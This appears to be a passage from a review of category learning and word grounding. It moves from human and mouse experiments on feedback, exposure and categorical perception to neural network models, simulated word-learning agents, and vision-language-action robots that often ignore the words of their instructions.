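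When categories have more features, some people learn them well from labelled examples and others do not. In *Strategy Development and Feedback Processing During Complex Category Learning*, Tilton-Bolowsky, Vallila-Rohter and Arbel (2021) used cartoon animals with ten features, each of which predicted the right category 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Thirty-eight adults studied 20 labelled animals, four times each, and took a test. They then learned a new set by guessing and being corrected. They scored 69.7 per cent after studying labels and 73.2 per cent after guessing, a difference that could be chance. But the share of people who used many features rose from 50 to 68 per cent, though practice may account for some of this because everyone did the labelled set first. The people who used many features in the labelled set averaged 80 per cent on it, so labels were enough for about half the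 group.

### When an explanation is available

Guessing makes even less difference for some concepts that teachers normally explain in words. Corral and Carpenter (2024), in *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, taught students to recognise a true experiment, which is a study that manipulates something, assigns people to groups at random and keeps everything else the same. After reading some slides, the students went through twelve descriptions of studies. Some guessed whether each was a true experiment before seeing the answer, and others just saw the answer. Some students in each group also received an explanation. The table combines six versions of this experiment, with 1,479 students tested between a few moments and a week later.

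| Test | Information given in training | Correct after guessing | Correct after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising true experiments | Answer only | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| Recognising true experiments | Answer and explanation | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Finding or repairing a flaw | Answer only | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| Finding or repairing a flaw | Answer and explanation | 39.2% | 40.5% |

Students answering at random would have scored 50 per cent on the recognition test and 25 per cent on the questions about flaws. An explanation raised recognition scores by about eight points. Making a guess raised them by less than two, and that increase could easily be due to chance. We would expect this from Harnad's contrast between toil and theft, since the students already knew the words in the explanation.

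Other researchers have found larger effects in both directions. Corral and Carpenter list nine earlier studies in which guessing was better, two in which watching was better and one with no direct difference. One suggested explanation is that people who guess concentrate on the features that separate the categories and stop noticing the rest, while people who watch keep learning what the members are like. A forager who learns by guessing might get very good at telling mushrooms from toadstools but know less about either.

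### What exposure does to a mouse's brain

The experiments that gave people no feedback measured their learning by how they sorted or compared things. Exposure might also leave changes that affect behaviour only later, when there is something to gain. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in mice.

The mice ran on a floating ball through two virtual corridors. The walls had patterns taken from photographs of textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. A sound played at an unpredictable point in each corridor, but it meant that water was available in only one of them. After about two weeks, thirsty mice were licking in the rewarded corridor before the sound came. Other mice, which were not thirsty and could not earn water, spent a similar amount of time in the same corridors. A third group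 saw only plain gratings on the walls.

Zhong and colleagues recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once in the visual areas of the brain. To find out how well each neuron distinguished the corridors, they calculated:

d′ = (mean response in corridor 1 − mean response in corridor 2) / average of the two standard deviations

A neuron that responds equally in both corridors has a d′ of 0. One with mean responses of 5 and 4, and standard deviations of 2, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. After training, many more neurons met this standard in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain. The increase was similar in rewarded and unrewarded mice and did not appear in mice that had seen only gratings. Most of the changes therefore seem to have come from looking at the patterns, although neuroscientists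 had usually attributed such changes to learning a task because they accompany better performance.

Even in mice that had never seen the corridors, activity in the visual areas differed enough to tell new leaf patterns from new circle patterns. Two leaf patterns cut from different parts of the same photograph were a harder pair and produced similar activity in untrained mice. Mice that had earned water in the corridor with the original leaf pattern also licked when they first saw the new one, where there was no water, but they stopped after about a week. By then, their neural responses to the two patterns had become more distinct. The same had happened in the unrewarded mice, for which neither pattern had any consequences.

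This is the best evidence here against the idea that learners need correction before a subtle difference registers. But it comes from mice that saw the same patterns again and again. The people sorting lines had to find what a varied set of pictures has in common, which is harder than telling two familiar pictures apart.

One change occurred only in the rewarded mice. A group of neurons in the anterior (front) visual areas became active in the rewarded corridor and went quiet when the water arrived. Their activity started to climb several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, just when licking increased, so they were not simply controlling the licking. When the mice first met the new leaf pattern, these neurons were more active on runs when the mouse licked than on runs when it did not. Once the mice had learned that this pattern brought no water, the activity faded.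 The medial neurons that distinguished the patterns did not show this difference between runs with and without licking.

To test whether exposure helped mice learn, Zhong and colleagues trained 23 more mice. Eleven had spent ten days running past the patterns they would later have to tell apart, seven had run past gratings, and five had done neither. On the first day that the mice had to lick for water, only the group that knew the patterns learned to distinguish the corridors. One of these mice stopped licking in the unrewarded corridor after about ten runs. After five days of training, all three groups were doing well, so exposure had made learning faster but had not been necessary. The benefit didn't come from getting used to the apparatus, because the mice that had run past gratings didn't share it. The researchers did not record neurons in these 23 mice, so the link between the medial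 changes and the faster learning is an inference.

### A division of labour

The logistic classifier shows how exposure might speed up learning from mistakes. After its two meals, it gave the good mushroom a probability of 0.53 and the bad one 0.39. These were close partly because both mushrooms had feature C. Suppose exposure had already split C into two slightly different features, one for each mushroom, so that they shared only the bias. The same two meals would then leave the good one at 0.62 and the bad one at 0.36, nearly doubling the difference.

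On this view, exposure makes things easier to tell apart, but learning which differences deserve a response takes correction. The new leaf pattern looked to the mice like one that meant water, and they learned to treat it differently only after a run of corridors without water. The visual areas of the unrewarded mice came to distinguish the two patterns just as well, but those mice had no reason to respond to them differently.

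Harnad's claim still stands for categories like the diagonal lines, which nobody learned from exposure alone and which people learned better by guessing than by watching. For categories that someone can explain, correction seems to matter much less. We don't yet know whether exposure helps people learn the difficult categories. None of these experiments showed people hundreds of unlabelled lines with a diagonal boundary and then measured how fast they learned from feedback. If they learned no faster than beginners, learning such categories would depend almost entirely on correction, as Harnad supposes.

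All of these studies also used things to look at or read. For categories such as "heavy", a learner has to lift something to be exposed to any regularities, and lifting it often provides the correction too.

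## What category learning changes in perception

Toadstools may no longer look much like mushrooms to a forager who has learned to avoid them. Psychologists call this categorical perception. People see members of different categories as more different, or members of one category as more alike, than their physical features predict. The usual example is the rainbow, in which wavelength changes smoothly but people see bands. A green and a blue look further apart than two greens separated by the same difference in wavelength.

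Harnad's group attributes the colour bands to inborn detectors, but Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, review evidence that colour words also play a part. They add that categorical perception may help explain how symbols originate, because it partly converts graded sensory signals into the either-or distinctions that naming requires.

To study how learning affects perception, researchers can invent a category and compare the same person's judgements before and after learning it. The effect of learning is hard to determine for colours, because nobody can test an adult who has never seen them.

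### How weights change distances

Suppose that toadstools have spots, edible mushrooms don't, and either can be tall or short. Score each feature as 1 or 0. The distance between two of them, as the learner sees it, is then:

distance = (weight of spots × difference in spots) + (weight of height × difference in height)

If spots and height both have a weight of 1, a tall toadstool is as far from a short toadstool as from a tall mushroom. A forager that learns from its meals will give spots more weight and height less, because only spots predict illness. With a weight of 1.5 for spots and 0.5 for height, the two toadstools are 0.5 apart and the tall toadstool is 1.5 from the tall mushroom, although none of them has changed.

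Researchers measure this with two differences:

between-category separation = average distance between members of different categories after learning − the same average before

within-category change = average distance between members of the same category after learning − the same average before

If the second number is negative, the category shows within-category compression. The table gives the averages for all pairs of the four kinds.

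| What the learner does | Weight of spots | Weight of height | Average within a category | Average between categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Attends to spots and neglects height | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Attends more to spots only | 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Neglects height only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Sees everything more sharply | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

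Separation and compression can therefore occur together or separately, depending on which weights change. The last row shows what mere exposure might do. The average distance between categories grows more than the average distance within them, but only because pairs from different categories started further apart. Greater distance between categories is not enough to show that someone has learned them, so researchers also need to know how distances within categories changed.

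### Kalamites and Lakamites

In *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) looked for these changes in people sorting unfamiliar textures. They drew twelve tiny squares, each a different pattern of 18 black and 18 white pixels, and paired them to make six features with two values each. Each texture contained 900 of these squares, scattered at random, so it looked like visual noise. In the easiest version, all six features differed between the two categories, Kalamites and Lakamites. In the others, five, four or three differed and the rest varied at random.

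In each of 400 trials, participants saw a texture from a set of 180 for 1.25 seconds, pressed K or L, and found out immediately whether they were right. To count as learners, they had to reach 80 per cent correct at least 60 trials before the end and stay there. In the first experiment, 28 of 42 people did this, 10 failed, and 4 repeatedly rose above 80 per cent and fell back below it.

The version expected to be hardest took the fewest trials to learn, an average of 138, and the version with four distinguishing features took the most, an average of 278. Everyone in a given version had the same distinguishing features, and some of the tiny patterns were easier to notice than others.

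In the second experiment, the researchers kept the versions with five and four telling features and added ratings before and after training. Each time, the 41 participants saw 40 pairs of textures, one texture after the other, and rated how different the two looked on a scale from 1 to 9. In half the pairs, both textures came from the same category. This time 24 people learned, but six of them were already above 80 per cent when the training began, apparently because they had learned from rating the pairs. The table excludes those six.

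| Participants | Pairs | Average rating before | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | Different categories | 5.04 | +1.80 |
| Learners | Same category | 4.01 | −0.43 |
| Non-learners | Different categories | 4.87 | +0.78 |
| Non-learners | Same category | 4.55 | +0.38 |

Only the learners' increase for different categories was unlikely to be due to chance. Their compression was reliable only in the easier version, where same-category ratings fell by 1.15. Across all participants, those who sorted more accurately at the end also showed a bigger gap between the two changes, with a correlation of 0.70.

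The non-learners are a useful control, since they saw as many textures and got as much feedback as the learners. But people weren't assigned to the two groups, which already differed before training. Future learners rated different-category pairs about a point higher than same-category pairs, while the smaller gap among non-learners could have been due to chance. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues think that the learners had picked up some of the features during the first round of ratings. The learners might also have found those features easy to see from the start, in which case part of the difference between the groups existed before the experiment.

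An online version gave slightly different results. Pérez-Gay, Thériault and colleagues (2017), in *How and Why Does Category Learning Cause Categorical Perception?*, gave 57 people textures made from smaller squares and varied which features mattered from person to person. The 41 learners showed both separation and compression. The 12 non-learners also came to see different-category pairs as more different, and the two groups differed reliably in compression but not in separation. Compression is more informative than its modest size suggests, because in both studies non-learners' ratings rose for every kind of pair, as in the last row of the mushroom table, while learners' ratings of same-category pairs fell.

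### Early and late responses in the brain

Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues also recorded voltages from the scalp while people sorted the textures, concentrating on two responses. The N1 is a dip in voltage at the back of the head between 150 and 220 milliseconds after a picture appears. Researchers usually associate it with telling things apart by sight. The late positive component is a rise in voltage further forward that starts after half a second or more, and researchers associate it with memory and decisions. The team compared learners' trials before and after each person reached 80 per cent correct, and non-learners' trials in the first and second halves of the task.

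Among learners, the N1 shrank by 0.63 microvolts in the first experiment and 1.12 in the second. Among non-learners, it shrank by only 0.15 and 0.10, which could be chance. The late response grew in learners in both experiments but did not change reliably in non-learners.

A reliable change in only one group does not show that the groups reliably differ. When the researchers tested the difference directly, the N1 result fell well short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the first experiment and was right at it in the second. The late response narrowly missed the threshold in the first experiment, and in the second it passed at one electrode but not across the whole region.

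Among 18 learners in the second experiment, those with a smaller N1 after learning reported that the categories looked more separate. The correlation was 0.60, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be between 0.14 and 0.84. The late response was related to accuracy but had no detectable relation to separation.

In the second experiment, the groups' N1 also differed from the start. Before learners reached 80 per cent, their N1 differed from that of non-learners by almost four microvolts, over three times as much as it later changed. The first experiment, in which nobody had rated pairs beforehand, showed no such difference. This fits the idea that the ratings had already taught some people what to look for, but it also means that the training accounts for only part of the difference in N1 between learners and non-learners.

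### A network that looks before it is corrected

To explain why learning should have these effects, the same group built a neural network that learns in two phases. In the 2017 version, each item is a list of 20 ones and zeros, some of which depend on the category. In the first phase, which stands for exposure, the network receives damaged copies of the items and adjusts its connections until it can restore the originals. It has to pass everything through three internal units, so it can't just copy the list and has to find patterns in it. In the second phase, the network names each item's category and uses its errors to change the connections again. After each phase, the researchers measured the distances between the internal units' representations of the items.

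The phases preserve different things. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, compare the first to a method that finds the direction in which items vary most, and the second to one that finds the direction with the largest value of:

S = variation between the categories / variation within the categories

If mushrooms vary a lot in height and only a little in spottiness, a network that could store only one number per mushroom would store height after the first phase of training and spottiness after the second. Toadstools of different heights would then be close together and far from the edible mushrooms. The network was trained only to reproduce and sort items, so the compression within categories and the separation between them were by-products. Both effects also appeared in Cangelosi and Harnad's simulated foragers,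 including those that learned from calls.

The model also predicts that learning should not change how things look if exposure has already separated the two categories, as it might with cats and cars. The second phase then only has to attach the names. In general, the fewer features distinguish two categories, the more the second phase has to rearrange and the larger the effect should be. But when hardly any features matter, the network discards so much variation that all distances shrink, which strengthens compression and weakens separation.

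People did not follow this pattern. In the online study, separation tended to get smaller as the number of telling features fell. Pérez-Gay and colleagues suggest that people with hard categories learned them late in the session and had little time to practise. In both studies that included ratings, people who took more trials to learn showed less separation, with correlations of about −0.5. The number of telling features may also have been a poor measure of what people had to learn, since any one of those features was enough to sort every texture. A person shown five could have found one and ignored the others. Both explanations are reasonable, but the model's most specific prediction remains unsupported.

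The model produces categorical perception, but this is weaker evidence for it because many other models do too. Some of them represent a category by its most typical member and others by its boundary. Goldstone and Hendrickson conclude that the effect is of little help in deciding which model is right.

### Different names or different looks

A simpler explanation for the ratings is that nothing looks different after learning. Someone comparing a Kalamite with a Lakamite may rate them as more different because their names differ. *Fickle Nature of similarity change* describes this as adding the name to the item's features. In the mushroom example, if spots and height keep their weights of 1 and the name is added with a weight of 0.5, the average distance within a category stays at 1.00 and the average between categories rises to 2.00. These averages are the same as for a forager who does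 see spots more clearly, so ratings of pairs cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Researchers once thought that names might explain everything about how people hear speech. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues played listeners a series of syllables that changed in equal steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". People were better at telling two of them apart when they heard them as different consonants. In the test, listeners heard two syllables and then a third, and decided which of the first two it matched. If they had remembered only the names, their chance of being right would have been:

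P = (1 + (p₁ − p₂)²) / 2

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of giving the first and second syllable a particular name, when there are two names to choose from. If people always give both syllables the same name, P is 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Listeners do better than this, so they retain something of the sound itself. But the formula becomes more accurate the longer they have to remember the sounds. This is a reason to be cautious about the texture results, because people had to remember the first texture in each pair for one second before they saw the other.

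Goldstone, Lippa and Shiffrin (2001), in *Altering object representations through category learning*, took names out of the comparison by asking people how similar the objects they had learned were to a neutral object that belonged to no category. Suppose an unnamed mushroom is tall and has no spots. For the untrained forager, its distance from a tall toadstool is 1 and from a short one is 2. If the forager then halves the weight of height, the difference between these distances shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Names could not have caused this change, because both toadstools have the same name and the new mushroom has none.

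Goldstone and colleagues found that the objects' representations had changed, mostly for objects in the same category, and that names had also biased the ratings, mostly for objects in different categories. The largest effect in the texture experiments was separation between categories, which could therefore reflect bias from names rather than a change in representation. This bias is a less likely explanation for the experiments' evidence of compression within categories.

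In *Category bias in similarity ratings* (2023), 209 students learned the surnames of nine blended faces. Those who learned families with shared features later rated relatives as more alike than equally similar faces from different families. When the surnames did not follow the features, sharing a surname made no difference. A shared name alone is therefore not enough to raise similarity ratings, at least for these faces. It could still raise them when it agrees with what people see, and Goldstone and Hendrickson note that a common label makes objects seem more alike particularly when the label suits the objects.

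Other tests have right and wrong answers. In *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, Goldstone (1994) used squares of four sizes and four levels of brightness. Some people learned to categorize the squares by size and others by brightness. Afterwards, they judged whether two squares were identical. People who had learned to categorize by brightness became better at noticing differences in brightness, especially between the two middle levels, which belonged to different categories.

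Silently naming the squares might help people tell them apart at the boundary, since a square called A and a square called B cannot be identical. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe experiments in which people told colours apart faster if the colours had different names, but lost this advantage while doing a second task that involved words. However, people who had sorted squares by brightness also improved on squares in the same category, where the names were no help. This improvement looks like a real gain in sensitivity. A larger weight on brightness should stretch the whole scale evenly, so the extra improvement at the boundary needs further explanation.

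Learning does not always have this effect. In *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998) found no effect when items varied in only one way, which left learners no irrelevant variation to ignore. They found compression without separation when items varied in several ways.

Animals provide the clearest evidence that such changes don't require words. In 1949, Douglas Lawrence trained rats to choose between black and white or between rough and smooth. He then trained them to go left when they saw black and right when they saw white. The rats that had already learned to choose between black and white learned the new task faster, even though it called for a different response. Natasha Sigala and Nikos Logothetis recorded from cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to sort pictures. The cells responded more strongly to the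 features that mattered for sorting. Goldstone and Hendrickson place these cells in the middle or later stages of visual processing, so the recordings do not show that learning alters the first stages.

### What a smaller N1 can tell us

The N1 occurs within a quarter of a second, which makes it hard to argue that learning affects only how people deliberately choose their ratings. But the recordings were made during the sorting task, not the ratings, so people who knew which features to look for may have been directing their attention to them in order to press the right key. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues say the change could reflect either how the brain extracts features or how much attention it gives them. If it reflects attention, the textures might look no different to someone who has no reason to sort them.

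Jonathan Folstein and colleagues partly addressed this by teaching people to categorise cars, then scanning their brains while they judged only whether two cars appeared in the same place. Visual areas still responded differently when the cars differed in the feature that had mattered for the categories. The effect outlasted the categorisation task, though scans are too slow to show whether it came early or late in the brain's response.

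The direction of the N1 change is also hard to interpret. *Newly learned categories induce pre-attentive categorical perception of faces* reports a larger early response, not a smaller one, when a face from a different learned category interrupted a run of faces. The results come from different comparisons, so they don't conflict, but neither a larger nor a smaller early response is a general sign that someone has learned a category.

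The researchers averaged the N1 response over Kalamites and Lakamites together, and it shrank for the whole mixture. Even a perfectly reliable N1 effect could therefore indicate only that a person has learned to sort the textures, not which ones that person would call Kalamites. For "Kalamite" to refer to one kind, something in the learner must respond differently to the two kinds, and the best evidence that it did is that people pressed the right keys. But the 180 textures came up two or three times each, so people could have got some answers right by remembering individual textures, which would not help them with a new one.

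A word can be grounded without categorical perception. Zebras and giraffes already look so different that learning their names does little to separate them further, yet "zebra" is just as well connected to zebras. In *Language writ large*, Harnad also distinguishes what a word refers to from what a statement means. Picking out Kalamites is different from saying something about them or understanding what someone else says about them.

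## How artificial agents learn words for objects, actions and properties

The people who learned to sort Kalamites from Lakamites could already see, press keys and follow instructions. An artificial agent can start with none of these abilities, and its designers know exactly what information it receives. This makes it a good way to test how much a learner with no words can learn from reward. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained such agents in simulated rooms.

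### Rewards for reaching the right object

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, placed an agent at one end of a room and two objects at the other. The agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image of its view and a single word, such as "pencil". It had eight actions, all steps or turns, and usually needed about 60 of them to reach an object. It earned 10 points for bumping into the object that matched the word, lost 10 for bumping into the other one and got nothing if it ran out of time. An agent that ignored the word would choose correctly half the time and average zero points.

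The agent was a neural network whose connections started at random strengths. One part processed the picture and another turned the word into a list of numbers. The network combined the two, kept a memory of earlier steps and gave each possible action a probability. Hill and colleagues trained it with a policy gradient method, a more elaborate version of the reward-only rule in the mushroom example. They did not tell it which words referred to shape and which to colour. It could learn this because, for example, pencils came in many colours and blue things came in many shapes.

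The 56 words covered 40 shapes, ten colours, two surface patterns, two relative shades and two directions. After successful training, the agent walked straight up to the objects and reliably chose the right one. It had learned slowly at first, partly because it had to learn to move and to tell objects from walls, and then much faster. Knowing some words also seems to have helped it learn others. Hill and colleagues compared an agent that already knew two words with one that knew 20. Both could see and move, but the one that knew 20 learned new words faster. It had also seen more kinds of object, so better vision may partly explain this.

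Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, gave a similar agent 59 words to learn, including "larger" and "smaller". With reward alone it learned nothing, even after millions of attempts. A single reward after as many as 300 steps gives little information about which steps, or which part of the scene, earned it. The researchers therefore also trained the network to predict the next picture from the current picture and the agent's action, the words of the instruction from what the agent could see, and rewards from stored experience. Agents trained on all three predictions learned fastest.

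The first two kinds of prediction are exposure learning, because they do not depend on whether the agent chose correctly. They had a similar effect to exposure in the mice, which learned more quickly which of two wall patterns meant water after they had run past both.

Hill and colleagues' agent learned words from reward alone. Its attempts ended after 100 steps and its network was simpler than that of the agent in the other study, but neither study tested which difference mattered. Even this agent learned faster with an extra task, in which it used the word and the last four views of an attempt to predict whether the reward had been positive, negative or zero. Both studies report the best five of 16 runs, so they show that such agents can learn words but not how often they would.

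### New phrases and an ambiguous word

An agent that has learned what "red" and "ladder" contribute to a phrase should be able to find a red ladder the first time someone asks for one. Hermann and colleagues taught agents 40 shape words, 13 colour words and about 90 per cent of the phrases that combine the two, then tested them on the remaining phrases. In each test the agent had to choose between two objects that both fitted phrases it had not met, so it could not succeed by ruling out the familiar one. The agents learned to choose correctly, even if they had met colour and shape words only in two-word phrases and so had to work out what each word added.

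Agents also applied words for relations to new shapes and colours. Agents that had learned "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes applied them almost perfectly to five new shapes. They applied "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less accurately, though better than chance.

If two features always occur together, like the rings and pale caps in the mushroom forest, reward cannot establish which one a word refers to. Hill and colleagues tested this with the made-up word "dax". During training, the word always went with a black pencil, and the agent met no other pencils and nothing else that was black. The researchers then asked for a dax and offered a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight colour words chose by colour, whether or not they had also learned eight shape words. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. All of them had earned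 their rewards for "dax" in the same way, so the difference came from the other words they knew.

These agents learned very little about verbs. In Hill and colleagues' study, the correct response to every word was to bump into an object it described. Hermann and colleagues also used longer instructions, such as to pick the red object next to the green one, but the instructions differed in which objects to pick and where to find them. The agent never had to distinguish picking something up from, say, pushing it, although Hermann and colleagues describe it as grounding language in actions.

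### A robot that learned from descriptions of what it did

Taniguchi, Taniguchi and Cangelosi (2017), in *Cross-Situational Learning with Bayesian Generative Models for Multimodal Category and Word Learning*, taught a robot words for actions as well as objects, without rewards. The robot, an iCub humanoid about the size of a small child, looked at one of up to three objects on a table and did something to it. A person described this in up to four words, such as "grasp front green cup". The word order varied, and nobody told the robot which word referred to the action, position, colour or object, so it had to work this out from what each word repeatedly occurred with.

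The robot's program sorted four types of sensory data (actions, positions, colours and objects) into separate sets of clusters while estimating which cluster each word belonged to. It assumed that a sentence mentions each type at most once. After 40 simulated trials with four-word sentences, it matched 98.9 per cent of the words it heard to the correct type, compared with 83.4 per cent without the assumption. After only 20 trials in which 60 per cent of the words were missing, the figure was 38.1 per cent even with the assumption.

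The simulated robot learned 14 words and the real one 16. Both learned colours well. The real robot formed separate clusters for bright green and dark green and connected "green" to both. Each robot chose the named object every time when given 12 new instructions with the objects in new places. Both robots had more trouble with the actions. Eight people watched videos of the simulated robot following instructions and recognised the intended action only 60 per cent of the time. The robot had learned "reach" and "touch" almost as synonyms, and it partly confused both with "grasp".

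Reaching for a cup and touching it differ only in whether the hand makes contact. The robot recorded 38 numbers about each action, of which 25 were joint angles and nine came from touch sensors. Because the joint angles depended on where the object stood, the program split some actions into several clusters and blurred the boundary between reaching and touching. Contact was a small part of what varied, which makes this a good example of the kind of category that Harnad thinks cannot be learned by exposure alone. Taniguchi and colleagues did not try giving rewards that depended on contact. For example, a learner rewarded for lighting a lamp that came on only when touched would have had a reason to give contact more weight.

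They also started with some prior learning. The robot recognised objects using a network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Robot builders now rely on far more prior learning than this.

### Where robots get their words today

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect many words with pictures from huge numbers of images and texts. They then train it to imitate demonstrations, mostly recorded by people steering a robot. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) says that these models can cope with new situations because of the vision-language model inside them. It adds that the demonstrations are much less varied than the earlier training data, and that imitating them weakens the links between words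 and images. *Actions as Language* (2025) proposes reducing this damage by rewriting the movements as ordinary sentences, so that the new training data is more like the old.

The model also has little need for the words in many demonstrations. According to *LangGap* (2026), popular tests such as LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, typically pair each arrangement of objects with a single task. A model can then tell from the picture what to do. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that had never received any instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that had received them.

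Researchers have found similar behaviour by changing the instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that had learned to put the salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". If the bottle was missing, it still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), blank instructions made little difference to one model's success at fetching objects, though it did much worse on longer tasks.

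Some models depend on the words of an instruction more than others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares two models on LIBERO tasks with unreadable instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 managed only 62 to 72 per cent.

A model that does worse without words must be using them, but it may be using them badly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that the recent models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions, but much less to instructions that name an object that is not there.

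Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied how the robot model π0.5 fails. They changed the instructions or the scenes and compared the robot's movements with those in its training. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, it might put a bowl there instead, as it had been trained to do. In 291 attempts where a movement from training would not have been good enough, it still made one 87 per cent of the time. Sometimes the new instruction made it perform another task it had been trained on, so the words did affect what it did.

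The model also responded to what it saw. In nine attempts, Chen and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and also shifted them. Each time, the gripper followed the object that now stood roughly where the named one used to be. The model had learned to connect the name with a place and could adjust its aim when the object there moved. A forager who learned this way would use "toadstool" for whatever grows under a particular tree.

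### Rewarding robots for their own attempts

Some developers add a stage in which the robot learns from its own successes and failures. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot that practises a task while the developers label each attempt with its outcome. A person may take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how well an attempt will turn out. The robot's model then trains on its own actions, each marked by whether it turned out better than predicted. This is much closer than imitation to the forager's situation. But the robot can improve at handling things without improving at words, and *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) notes that research on such training has mainly examined how it benefits performance.

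In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of learning from reward on vision, language and movement. They used OpenVLA, a model that divides each component of a movement into 256 levels and predicts the level as if it were a word. One copy learned in simulation to put a named object in a receptacle, earning a reward of 0.1 for holding the correct object and 1 for placing it correctly. Another copy learned by imitating 16,000 demonstrations. The two did about equally well on familiar objects and tables, but the copy that learned from reward did 42.6 per cent better on new ones.

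The rewarded model improved most at coping with changed positions and disturbances. It also improved moderately in what Liu and colleagues call semantics, which they tested with new phrasings, new receptacles, new objects and choices between two objects. They suggest that it had learned a way of grasping that depended less on the type of object. In one of their examples, the imitating model kept trying to grasp something it was already holding. A robot that stops making this mistake will score higher on new objects even if it has learned nothing more about their names.

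Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained a version of π0.5 by imitation on four sets of LIBERO tasks and then rewarded it when its own attempts succeeded. During this practice, its success rate rose from about 80 to 88 per cent. Before and after the practice, they tested it in scenes where objects had swapped places, and with instructions that asked for something new.

| Task set | Swapped objects, before reward | Swapped objects, after reward | New instruction, before reward | New instruction, after reward |
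|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55.4% | 55.4% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Object | 23.8% | 22.4% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Goal | 40.2% | 40.4% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Long | 15.2% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% |

On average, the model succeeded about 34 per cent of the time with swapped objects and about 18 per cent with new instructions, both before and after practice. These figures come from a single training run, and longer practice might have helped. But the robot practised with the original scenes and instructions, where repeating a familiar movement earned the full reward, so learning which object the words referred to could not increase its reward.

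Changing the demonstrations helped more. Chen and colleagues made mirror images of the scenes, so that the same instruction called for a different movement in each version, and trained the model on matching pairs. Its average success rate with swapped objects rose from 36 to 59 per cent. On a real robot arm, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. DeepMind's agents already had to use the words, because a word could go with either object in the room and an agent that ignored it earned nothing on average. For learning words, whether a robot has to use them to succeed seems to matter more than whether it learns from reward or from demonstrations.

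Developers could also reward robots for following the words of an instruction separately from completing the task. Some developers train networks to recognise success, but *CounterAlign* (2026) observes that these networks capture whether the robot completed a task, not whether its actions matched the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) separates the two by measuring how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. A robot that touches the right cup passes this test even if it then drops the cup.

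### What a movement adds to a verb

Most of these tests concern nouns. Verbs are harder to test, partly because an action often leaves a visible result, and a learner might recognise the verb from that result alone. For example, a learner who sees a cloth unfolded and later sees it folded can reasonably infer that someone folded it, even without seeing the action.

Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, measured how much the movement adds. They used 27,271 episodes in which people had steered a real robot arm, each with a written instruction containing one of 17 verbs. They trained one classifier to guess the verb from the arm's movements, another to guess it from the first and last pictures, and a third to guess it from both. For each, they estimated:

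information about the verb = uncertainty before seeing the evidence − uncertainty after seeing it

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Movement added 0.059 bits of information about the verb to what the pictures gave, while the pictures added 0.282 bits to what movement gave, almost five times as much.

"Move" and "put" accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from movement. These two actions can have similar results, so how the arm moved helps to tell them apart. Movement gave no measurable improvement for "fold". These findings support the idea that a verb can depend on how someone does something as well as on what they achieve, but the contribution of movement was small. It might be even smaller compared with a full video, since Li and colleagues compared the movement with only two still pictures.

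Many vision-language-action models turn movements into a limited set of codes, which the network predicts in the same way as words. Engineers usually design the codes so that a program can rebuild the original movement as accurately as possible. But two movements can be numerically close and still be described by different verbs. Li and colleagues tested three common types of code and found that all of them preserved less information about verbs than the original movements did. The more the codes compressed the movement, the less of this information they generally preserved.

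Their alternative, called SALT, learns codes that also fit the language. It feeds the codes for an episode to a language model, whose own connections stay fixed, and the language model tries to produce the instruction. SALT then adjusts the codes to reduce:

total error = error in rebuilding the movement + error from using a limited set of codes + λ × error in predicting the instruction

The number λ sets how much weight the language gets. With this change, some codes came to stand for particular kinds of action. One appeared almost only in episodes of flipping, and another appeared mostly in episodes of turning, including some with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes a turn without using the word "turn".

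Li and colleagues then trained three robot models that differed only in their codes and gave each 96 attempts at four simulated tasks. The model with SALT codes succeeded in 71.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 42.7 per cent for a model with the same kind of code but no language requirement and 31.2 per cent for one with FAST, an existing compression method.

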